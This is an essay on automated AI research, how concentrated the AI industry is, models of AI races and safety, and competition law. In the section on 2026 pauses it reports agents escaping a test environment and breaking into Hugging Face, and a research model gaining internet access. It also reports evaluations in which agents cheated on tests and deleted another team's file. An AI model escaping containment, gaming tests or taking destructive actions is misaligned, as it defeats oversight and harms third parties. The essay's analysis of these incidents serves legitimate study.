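AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose a developer's staff have 100 ideas a month and enough chips to test 20. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000, the developer can still test only 20. Choosing the best 20 from a longer list speeds up its research, but by much less than ten times.

How much automated researchers could speed up AI progress without more chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this and got two opposite results. In their main model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour and compute became strong complements,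 with an elasticity of substitution near zero. Extra researchers would then achieve little without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Developers use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. This estimate doesn't settle the dispute, because a cleverer researcher might have learned as much from fewer experiments.

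People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. The paper leaves out compute bottlenecks by design.

### How much research do models already do?

By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research, however, because much of the extra code may have little value. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

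The best evidence on the pace of research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal test results. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

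In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. But its estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny suggests that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

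Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that even describing how it does research would help its rivals.

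A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. Capability comes from compute as well as better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast.
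2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. If Cotra's assumptions are right, the shortage of compute for experiments already cancels most of the benefit of automated labour, but progress has still sped up.

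METR's result doesn't show that the acceleration will continue by itself. AI could have raised the pace only once, and by Cotra's third step, even holding the new pace takes more and more AI labour. Many forecasters nevertheless expect much more acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that, if nobody deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR's report was the largest reason they changed their minds.

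### A three-month lag at two speeds

Even if followers stay the same number of months behind, faster progress makes the gap in capability larger. The leader's advantage in efficiency is

yearly growth factor ^ (lag in months ÷ 12).

If efficiency grows threefold a year, a developer with a three-month lead gets 3^0.25, or 1.32, times as much out of the same chips as its followers. If efficiency grows thirtyfold, it gets 30^0.25, or 2.34, times as much. With a lag of seven months, closer to where many open-weight models are now, the advantage is 1.9 times at threefold growth and 7.3 times at thirtyfold growth.

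Thirtyfold growth is not an extreme assumption. Cotra thinks methods would need to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If the starting rate is threefold growth a year, the faster rate would be 16-fold to 27-fold a year.

Zhang and colleagues estimate from OpenRouter data that a model three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival sells about twice as much. If the overall pace of progress doubled and the lag stayed at three months, the leading model would sell about four times as much.

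A wide lead isn't necessarily permanent. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, which could produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. For example, if a program uses 50 percent of a chip's potential, research can at most double the program's speed. Once the leader reaches such limits, followers close the gap by reaching the same limits later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to turn it into something that lasts longer, such as more chips or customers who can't easily leave.

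The lead may also do little to improve the product for many customers. Automated research works best on problems where a computer can check the answer, so a developer could move far ahead in writing efficient code without offering a much better assistant to a lawyer or a nurse.

### Rivals automate too

OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that Anthropic isn't the only developer using AI for research. Developers that are behind can also pay to use the leader's models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models that anyone can use and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly. A leader that sells access to its best model may therefore be helping its rivals do better research.

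A better model helps the leader less if a rival has more chips, because the rival can run more copies of a weaker model. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one extra ECI point helps research about as much as running 16 to 35 percent more copies. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, a follower three months behind could match the leader's AI labour with 1.7 to 2.9 times as many chips for running its models. At twice that pace, it would need 2.9 to 8.2 times as many. These estimates combine two older studies and are very rough, but they suggest that automated research favours whoever owns the most chips at least as much as whoever has the best model. The owner of the most chips could be Google, or another company with its own data centres, rather than the current leader.

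Automating AI research would reduce some leaks and make others worse. Fewer researchers would know enough to help a rival by changing jobs. But stolen weights would be more valuable, because a thief could use the model to build the next one. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A thief would still need enough chips to use either.

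A leader also speeds up its rivals by giving them a target. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges a tension between leading the industry towards safer practices and accelerating the whole field.

### Can a leader afford to keep its best model to itself?

Holding a model back protects the know-how in it but gives up sales, which help pay for chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in their theory, in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better models. A developer that stopped selling would break the loop unless investors replaced the lost revenue. They might, since they already finance much of the industry's spending, but Anthropic's compute commitments of about $895 billion would be hard to meet without customers.

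A developer that keeps its best model private loses less if it sells customers the second-best one, and faster progress reduces the loss further. Suppose a developer is three months ahead and uses each new model only internally for the first month, so the model it sells is two months ahead of its rivals'. With thirtyfold annual growth in efficiency, a two-month lead is an efficiency advantage of 30^(1/6), or 1.76, which is more than a three-month lead provides with threefold growth. Customers and competitors would then see less of what the leader can do, though its products would still look better than anyone else's.

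Keeping models internal also uses compute that could serve customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work, with independent auditors verifying how companies use it. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

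Anthropic is testing a different limit, under which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei has said the wait may grow, and recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The wait reduces Anthropic's lead by slowing its own research, while the pause helps protect that lead by keeping its newest models away from rivals who might distil them.

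The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's progress by at most two weeks for each model, because research continues with the previous one. Two weeks of progress improves efficiency by about 4 percent if efficiency grows threefold a year, and by about 14 percent if it grows thirtyfold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, predicts that following the rule throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the predicted delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. A developer that was the only one to wait 90 days could lose most of a three-month lead, so it has a strong reason to want the longer wait to apply to its rivals too.

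## Does a more concentrated industry take more care over safety?

A developer that holds a model back for safety gives up part of its lead, and a developer with close rivals has little lead to give up. This suggests that a more concentrated industry would take more care, and most formal models of AI races support this. But in the same models, developers rush when they expect a large prize for winning. An industry that is still becoming concentrated may therefore be more dangerous than one that is already concentrated.

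### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise. If μ is high, capability matters a lot and a team gains little by choosing a lower safety level.

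A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. They choose the same safety level, so each wins half of the time. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), there are two effects:

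- Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team gets s instead of s × (1 − e).
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε ÷ 2.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ ÷ (2 × e).

With μ and e both at 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If the teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study profit-sharing by the winner, which is one way to make losing less painful.

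With n teams, each has a 1 in n chance of winning, so n replaces the 2 in the formula. Adding a rival makes a team more reckless because the team is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
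|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

An extra team can lower the risk only when μ is high and each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When e is 1, a third team lowers the risk once μ is above about 5.1, but at that point the risk with two teams is only 5 percent.

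### What rivals know about each other

When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead. If its lead over the second team is Δ (delta), it chooses

s = Δ ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. A leader far ahead can therefore be completely safe, while a leader with an equal rival takes no precautions at all.

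*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Frontier AI looks dangerous by this measure. Leading developers are often only months apart, they can see how close they are from published test scores, and a model three months ahead sells about twice as much.

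Secrecy also has dangers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this effect because the teams in their model choose only once. In a longer race, a developer willing to go slowly if its rival does needs to see what the rival is doing.

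Safety also depends on how the follower behaves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds that a weak or moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower may use it while still behind, and then catching up can make it more careful. Companies are usually less hostile to each other than states at odds over security, so competition between American developers is probably closer to the case of the moderately hostile follower.

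### The prize for winning

Gan's own model treats the number of developers separately from the size of the prize. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins them all, so each bears only part of the danger it adds by moving faster.

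A developer accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ (kappa) measures how much an early finish improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and π (pi) is the prize as a share of what the industry is worth at the end. With three developers, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. For a single developer, it is 0.25 percent. The single developer in the table below is equivalent to Gan's case in which all developers set their pace jointly.

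| Developers | Threshold for a month's delay | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These risks depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would spend half of their compute on research. If that risk is 25 percent instead, joint pacing reduces it to about 4 percent. The ranking is more reliable than the levels, but it also assumes, among other things, that each new developer brings its own chips. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which developers divide a fixed pool of resources, and splitting up the industry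 still shifts resources towards speed.

The size of the prize matters as much as the number of rivals. With three developers, cutting π from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, and raising it to 0.75 increases the risk to 81 percent, as would adding a fourth developer. By Gan's formula, five developers that expect to share the market (π at 0.1) have a threshold of 4.25 percent. Two that expect only one of them to prosper (π at 0.9) have a threshold of 7.25 percent, so they would be more reluctant to wait. Ranking these two industries by HHI would put them in the wrong order for safety, because the HHI measures how developers divide the market today, not what they expect to win.

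Leakage reduces what a developer can gain by being first. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of a single developer. Real leaks take months, and with κ at 7.5 percent, a four-month lead improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 35 percent and a seven-month lead by about 69 percent. Measures that stop distillation could therefore make developers race harder, although a developer that already has a long lead can wait with less risk. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

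A leader can also share other discoveries with a follower in exchange for the follower giving up a dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this exchange in *The IAEA Solution*. They find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

### The case for several developers

A developer without rivals can take care over safety without falling behind, but it may choose not to. Even in Gan's model, a single developer considers only its own losses. If a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $1 trillion and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, the company has reason to guard against less than a tenth of the total harm.

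Customers with a choice can punish an unsafe developer by leaving. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which buyers may find out that a developer has ignored safety and then refuse its product. Suppose an unsafe developer works twice as fast as a careful one and so gets two thirds of the market instead of half. If we ignore the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, neglecting safety becomes less profitable than taking care once the chance of being found out is above 25 percent, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2. If precautions cost a tenth of the market's value, the chance has to be above 40 percent.

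Pressure from buyers works best against harm that falls on the buyers themselves. A company will drop a coding agent that deletes its files, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger commit a crime.

Staff may press developers harder on safety than customers do. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that commercial pressure towards the bottom is also very real. His account is plausible because experienced researchers are scarce, but he has an obvious interest in it.

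Several developers also make it less likely that every model fails in the same way. Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of frauds, and a bank uses both. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 percent.

Frontier models probably have much in common, because developers use similar methods and some distil one another's models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in each of its capability tests. Having a second developer helps with such faults only if its model fails in different cases.

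The strongest reason to want several developers is that none of them then holds decisive power. Korinek and Vipra worry that a dominant developer could turn economic power into political power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", although OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, since it trails Anthropic in revenue. Rivals also make a regulator's threat to ban a developer's model more credible, because customers can switch to another. Banning the only model would shut down everything that depends on it.

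More developers also mean more chances that one will be reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of taking a step that the others would refuse, the chance that someone takes it is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five. Concentration therefore reduces the risk of an accident caused by haste but makes carelessness or abuse of power by the surviving developer more dangerous.

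### Safety knowledge as an intangible asset

A method for making models safer is an intangible asset. Every developer can use it at the same time, and the inventor usually can't charge them for it. Suppose a method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of four developers $20 million in accident costs. It is worth $80 million to the industry, but no developer will pay for it alone. If the four merged, the new company would fund it. This is another argument for concentration, though public funding of safety research could solve the same problem without a merger.

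A developer that has found a safety method often loses little by publishing it, and may gain. Suppose three developers each cause a third of the danger, and one finds a method that cuts its own share by 30 percent. The total danger falls by 10 percent if that developer keeps the method to itself, and by 30 percent if the others adopt it too. A developer that would suffer from a rival's catastrophe therefore has good reason to share. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation that any rival can follow.

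Developers have less reason to publish safety methods that also improve the product. Training that stops an agent from cheating makes it safer and more useful to customers, so a developer could lose sales by sharing the method. Rivals may also not use the safety methods that are freely available. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that four developers' safeguards differed widely, and proposed a common minimum of defences that some of their peers already use.

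Better safety knowledge can also lead developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the pace stayed the same. But the three developers respond by using more of their compute for capabilities, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. In August it announced that it was pausing some of its training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). One reason was that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, which was early evidence that its next model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused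 training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue both times it paused, so a close rival doesn't make short pauses impossible. But a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has reasons to pause whatever its market position, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping its customers' trust. OpenAI says in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) that pausing hurt its competitive position and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind.

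Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to secure its weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer intends. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

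Lifland forecasts a much smaller effect, estimating that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic loses little progress because research continues during the delay.

Anthropic may lose little for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model that falls six weeks behind an otherwise identical rival sells about 28 percent less, while one that falls three days behind sells about 2 percent less. How much Anthropic loses depends on how much of the lost time it makes up.

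Anthropic had the highest revenue of any AI start-up, so its choice fits the theory that a leader is freer to wait. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the people who run Anthropic care about safety more than most. We can't distinguish between these explanations from one company's decision. Seeing what the same company does when its rivals get closer would be better evidence.

Many people inside the industry think competition limits what one developer will do. 1,386 employees of frontier developers say in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the whole frontier needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

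Gan's model suggests that one developer can do little to reduce the risk by itself. If one of three cuts its capabilities research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter as much as it would if all three made the same cut. An agreement among them to make that cut might not be lawful.

### Do the leaders' models behave better?

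In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing its own safety tests of many developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

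| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

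This pattern fits the idea that leaders have more room to take care than followers. But developers may instead become leaders because their agents cheat less, since companies prefer agents that do the work properly. In that case competition rewards safety. AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers blame training and alignment methods, CyberScoop reports. If those findings apply here, capability alone does not explain the pattern.

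All of these developers compete in the same market, so the differences between them can't show whether a more concentrated market would be safer. Market position also explains little of the almost eightfold difference between Google's two models, since the company faced much the same rivals with both. The tracker may provide better evidence later. It helps buyers find out which agents cheat, and sales over the following months will show whether buyers care.

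## What can competition law do about concentration built on intangible assets?

Governments could use their existing laws against monopoly on AI developers. But judges worked out much of that law in cases about oil, banks and shoes, and it is harder to apply to a firm whose main assets are files and skilled people.

### What the law forbids

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act bars a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. EU law similarly lets the European Commission block mergers that would significantly impede competition, and it forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. Separate rules cover agreements among rivals.

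Dominance itself is legal in both systems. A developer that takes most of the market by training the best model does not break competition law, and in the United States it may even charge a monopoly price.

Because proving a case takes years and AI markets change in months, a court could easily find that the market in the original complaint no longer exists. A frontier model loses half of its market share in about twelve weeks. Even in social media, the market changed during a case. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC lost in 2025 because the court found that Meta's services had by then converged with TikTok and YouTube. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, points out that the ruling doesn't establish what would have happened if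 Instagram had stayed independent.

Falling prices cause a similar problem. If a developer cuts its price by 80 percent when competition would have led it to cut by 90 percent, customers pay twice the competitive price. To prove this, an authority has to estimate the competitive price, which nobody ever charged.

Even the strongest remedy, breaking up the firm, works differently on a non-rival asset. Suppose a court splits the leading developer into two equal companies. Both can have a complete copy of the weights, so customers gain a second supplier immediately. But the companies must divide the research staff, chips and revenue. If each can spend only half as much on its next model as the undivided firm would have, then in Sutton's theory, with β at 4, that model will be 16 percent worse. Breaking up only the leader could therefore let its closest rival overtake both companies.

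### Hiring a rival instead of buying it

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the entire staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised about $1.3 billion less than a year earlier. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports that Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection remained a separate company. Firms must notify the US authorities before a large acquisition, but hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence may not count as one.

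Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, hiring its founders and about two thirds of its staff. Google rehired the founders of Character.AI that August and licensed the company's technology. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of inference chips, and hired its chief executive.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger. The CMA reasoned in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team is the core of the business. Acquiring a team with relevant know-how may therefore be a merger even if the buyer takes nothing else. This fits the evidence that the capability behind a model depreciates more slowly than the model itself.

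The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal. Inflection's chatbot had few users, and competitors could easily have copied its features. American guidelines would probably have led to the same result. When firms with shares of a and b percent merge, the HHI rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

The US authorities presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration and leaves it above 1,800. A firm with 60 percent of the market could buy a start-up with 0.8 percent and add only 96 points, too few to trigger the presumption.

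It is hard to predict which small rivals will become large ones. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) lists developers' scores on a general knowledge test in February 2024, a month before Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Inflection's model scored 79.6 and Anthropic's 78.5. Anthropic already had more business customers, but few people would have predicted that it would overtake OpenAI in revenue two years later.

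American courts can take future competition into account. The Supreme Court has said that Section 7 concerns "probabilities, not certainties", and in 2023 an appeals court accepted a market for cancer tests that were mostly still in development. But this standard is hard to apply to start-ups. Suppose a start-up has a 10 percent chance of becoming a rival that would save customers $20 billion. Its disappearance costs them $2 billion on average, but it would probably have failed anyway, so an authority that has to show probable harm might lose the case.

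Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine whether firms use these deals to avoid merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the authorities to block or reverse any that break the law. The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq. The department could impose a fine but probably won't try to undo the deal, according to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that relays New York Times reporting. The maximum fine for failing to notify a merger is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million a year, which is small for Nvidia, a company worth $5.4 trillion.

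### Cloud partnerships

A large company can also gain influence over a developer by investing in it. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three such relationships. According to the public figures it cites, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

In return, the cloud companies received equity and some rights to revenue. They also received, to varying degrees, exclusivity, a say in decisions and access to the developers' intellectual property. The developers got discounted computing power but had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. This spending requirement gives a cloud company an advantage over other investors. If it invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of that on cloud services that cost $2 billion to provide, the investor's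 net cost is $3 billion, while a pension fund would pay the full $4 billion for the same stake.

The FTC's staff did not say whether any of this was illegal. They were concerned that cloud companies might limit other developers' access to chips, that developers would find it harder to switch cloud providers, and that the investors could use confidential information to build competing models. A developer's contract with an investor may therefore give a competitor know-how that the developer keeps from its other rivals.

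In March 2025 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, closed its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) after deciding that the partnership did not qualify for merger review. The CMA thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, so it had to look for a later increase in control. Meanwhile, the partners had loosened their terms. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, but the CMA found that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft overall. Merger law works less well for partnerships, where control can shift a little with each new contract, than for deals that change control on a particular day.

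### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX's merger with xAI in February 2026 gave xAI a richer owner. It did not remove a competitor, because SpaceX had no frontier models of its own. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that some people saw the merger as a bailout.

SpaceX's purchase of the code editor Cursor is more of a concern for competition, because SpaceX now owns a product that sells its rivals' models alongside its own. DevOps.com's December 2026 article *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* reports that SpaceX has renamed the editor after its own model.

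Whether SpaceX would gain by removing rival models depends on how many customers would leave. If it earns $5 a month from a customer who uses a rival's model and $12 from one who uses Grok, removing the rivals is profitable as long as more than about 42 percent of the customers using rivals' models stay and switch to Grok. Programmers switch readily to better models, so removing them would be risky while Grok is behind. Making Grok the default would be safer. SpaceX also gains feedback on which suggestions programmers keep.

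### What the authorities are investigating

Several cases involving AI were open in late 2026. The table includes those described in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) and others mentioned above.

| Case | Authority | Main question | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Groq | US Justice Department | Did a licence disguise a merger? | Open, no conclusion |
| Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face | US Justice Department | Could Nvidia tie open-weight developers to its chips? | Inquiry under way |
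| The same purchase | EU regulators | Will Nvidia keep the site open to rival hardware? | Under scrutiny |
| Arm's processor designs | FTC | Does Arm use its designs to disadvantage chipmakers it competes with? | Reportedly open |
| Nvidia and Run:ai | EU court | Could the Commission review a deal below its usual thresholds? | Ruling due in December |
| Meta's rules for chatbots on WhatsApp | European Commission | Did Meta shut out rival assistants? | Interim order in June |
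| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA | Did the hiring reduce competition? | Cleared in 2024 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA | Was there a merger? | Closed in 2025 |

Most of the open cases concern chips or distribution, where a few firms have held their positions for longer than any model developer has.

The Hugging Face purchase shows why a firm's sales are a poor guide to the importance of its assets. Nvidia agreed to pay about 86 times the site's annual revenue of $150 million. EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, so the deal would usually not be reviewed. If Nvidia wins the Run:ai case, the Commission may find it harder to review purchases of small companies with valuable software.

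### Remedies that leave the asset with its owner

A developer can still grow by winning customers when its mergers are blocked, so blocking them sacrifices little scale. It may discourage investors in start-ups, who often hope to sell to a larger firm. Suppose a start-up has a 10 percent chance of being worth $10 billion on its own and a 40 percent chance of selling to the market leader for $1 billion. Its expected value is $1.4 billion. If the leader cannot buy it and the next bidder offers $600 million, the expected value falls by 11 percent. Blocking every large buyer would reduce it further.

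Interoperability and data portability also leave the developer's assets intact. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) compares them to the rules that let people keep their phone number when they change provider. A developer loses the profit it made from customers who stayed only because leaving was difficult, but it has more reason to improve its models. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider going further and requiring competitors to train a shared model on data that each of them keeps. Each developer would then benefit from the others' users, but none would have much reason to pay for better data.

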